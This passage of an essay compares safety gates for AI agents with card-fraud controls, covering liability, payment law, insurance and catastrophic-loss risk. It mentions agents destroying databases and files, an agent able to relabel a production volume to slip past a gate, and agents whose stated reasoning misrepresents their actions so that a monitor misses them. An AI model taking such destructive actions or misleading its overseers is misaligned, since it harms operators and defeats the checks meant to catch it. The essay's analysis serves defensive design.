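Software contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability at what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose a company pays $2,400 a year for an agent, which then destroys a database worth $1,000,000. The supplier would owe at most $2,400. If each wrong block costs $2, the company would want to block any action whose chance of destroying the database is above the earlier threshold of two in a million. The supplier's own costs would justify blocking only above about 830 in a million.

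Suppliers also care about their reputations, and the attention that the PocketOS deletion received shows why. But the operator still bears most of the loss, while the gate's developer makes most of the choices. Card networks avoid this mismatch by letting the issuer choose its own threshold, which operators can't do with auto mode or Auto-review.

The law on payments by agents is less clear than the law on stolen cards. Under the US Truth in Lending Act, a purchase counts as unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. If a customer gives their card to an agent and the agent buys the wrong camera, the shop can argue that the agent had authority. For bank accounts, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't protect customers against transfers by someone they gave their access code to, unless they had already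 told the bank that this person was no longer authorized. Congress wrote both laws with people in mind, and it is uncertain how far they apply to agents.

Banks' own reimbursement guarantees have the same gap. RBC's *Always Practice Safe Banking* promises to reimburse several kinds of unauthorized transactions, including those resulting from fraud, theft or negligence by the bank. A mistake by an agent the customer chose doesn't clearly fit any of these. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reports that banks are also rewriting their terms of service to ban agents. A bank could then argue that a customer who used one anyway had broken the contract.

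A company can't easily blame its agent for harm that doesn't involve payments. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. These rules help outsiders, such as a customer whose data an agent leaks, more than they help a company whose agent deletes the company's database.

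The EU's new product liability directive has the same limit. It excludes data used for professional purposes, so it wouldn't help a company like PocketOS. It might help in a case like the deleted home directory, because it treats software as a product and a person could claim for private files that defective software destroyed. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

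Insurance fills only part of the gap. Standard US general liability policies exclude the loss of electronic data, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, added optional exclusions for generative AI. Some cyber policies pay to restore lost data, but a company has to check whether they cover mistakes by its own software as well as attacks. Companies can also buy specialist cover, such as the insurance Armilla began offering through Lloyd's of London in 2025 against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected.

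An insurer that did cover agents' mistakes would have the same reason as a card issuer to improve the gate. It could charge lower premiums to companies that limit their agents' permissions and keep backups where the agents can't reach them, and it could use claims from many companies to learn which gates work.

### When the action changes too

A card network learns from fraud against all of its customers, while most operators see only their own agents. Suppose one action in 10 million is catastrophic and a company's agents take 20,000 actions a day. That company would have one catastrophe about every 500 days, but 1,000 such companies would have about two a day. A provider that served all of them could learn much faster if they reported what happened. Even then, the cases might have little in common. The PocketOS agent used a token with too much access, the Windows script followed hidden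 links, and the Mac command named the wrong folder.

There are enough ordinary agent actions to set a false-positive rate, but labeled examples of dangerous ones have to come from planted tests or trial runs on a copy of the system. A command doesn't include the size of the possible loss, so the gate has to look up what the command would affect, and narrower permissions have to limit the loss.

The evidence about an agent's action is harder to trust than the evidence about a card purchase. A thief can imitate an ordinary customer's purchases, but can't rewrite the cardholder's history or the network's counts. An agent writes the command, any script it runs and the explanation for both. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, a language model that read only the agents' reasoning caught just 5% of the cases in which an agent's stated intention didn't match its payment, because the contradiction was in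 the payment details. A gate should therefore rely mostly on records that the agent can't change, such as the hosting company's list of production volumes. If the agent can relabel a production volume as a test volume, that list isn't reliable either.

A wrongful block usually does little harm, since the agent can try another approach, unless the task is dangerous to leave half done. A declined card payment changes nothing, but an agent that has taken a website offline to move its database may leave the site down if a gate blocks the next step. For such tasks, the gate should check the whole sequence before the first step, or the operator should make sure the agent can always return to a working state.

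### The case for the analogy

The calculations behind fraud control apply even when no money changes hands, so base rates and false-positive budgets matter as much for shell commands as for purchases. Step-up checks and retry limits also carry over.

The premises that fail for agents weren't always true of payments either. Banks, networks and lawmakers made them true by introducing chargebacks, spending limits, liability rules and records of who approved what. Agent operators can build equivalents of some of these. A narrow permission limits the loss, as a spending limit does, and a delayed deletion gives the owner time to object, as a chargeback does. With these in place, a mistaken deletion looks much more like a mistaken purchase, and a score can handle the remaining risk. This doesn't work for a leaked secret, because nobody can take it back.

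### Average losses and the single worst loss

The most serious difference is that card issuers manage average losses, whereas a company that fears a catastrophe has to worry about a single loss. Suppose an issuer handles a million purchases a year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a €100 fraud. It expects to lose €100,000, with a standard deviation of about €3,200, so it can budget for the loss. A company with a 10% chance each year of losing a €1,000,000 database has the same expected loss, but any year in which the loss happens costs it the full €1,000,000. If that closes the company, there are no later years over which to average the loss.

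A gate that minimizes average losses can therefore be the wrong choice. Suppose a company's agents cause $100,000 a year in small losses and have a 5% chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 loss that would bankrupt it. The company can choose between two gates:

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small losses prevented | 95% | 40% |
| Catastrophes prevented | 0% | 99% |
| Average loss that remains each year | $55,000 | $60,500 |
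| Chance of bankruptcy within ten years | 40% | 0.5% |

Gate A has the lower average loss and would probably score better on a benchmark that counts every harmful action equally, but a company that wants to survive should choose gate B. The operator can therefore still use scoring despite the objection, but has to measure and limit catastrophic misses separately. Financial firms don't rely on a score for their largest risks either. A hard limit on total order size would have stopped Citigroup's $444 billion mistake regardless of what the trader clicked.

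Insurance can make catastrophic losses more predictable by pooling them across many companies. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies that each have an independent 5% chance of losing $1,000,000 in a year, it expects to pay $50 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $7 million. But agents at many companies run on the same few models, so their mistakes may not be independent. If the only risk were a 5% chance each year that a faulty model update would cause that loss at all 1,000 companies, the insurer would still pay an average of $50 million a year, but it would typically pay nothing in 19 years out of 20 and owe $1 billion in the other. Developers can reduce this risk by releasing each update to a small share of customers first.
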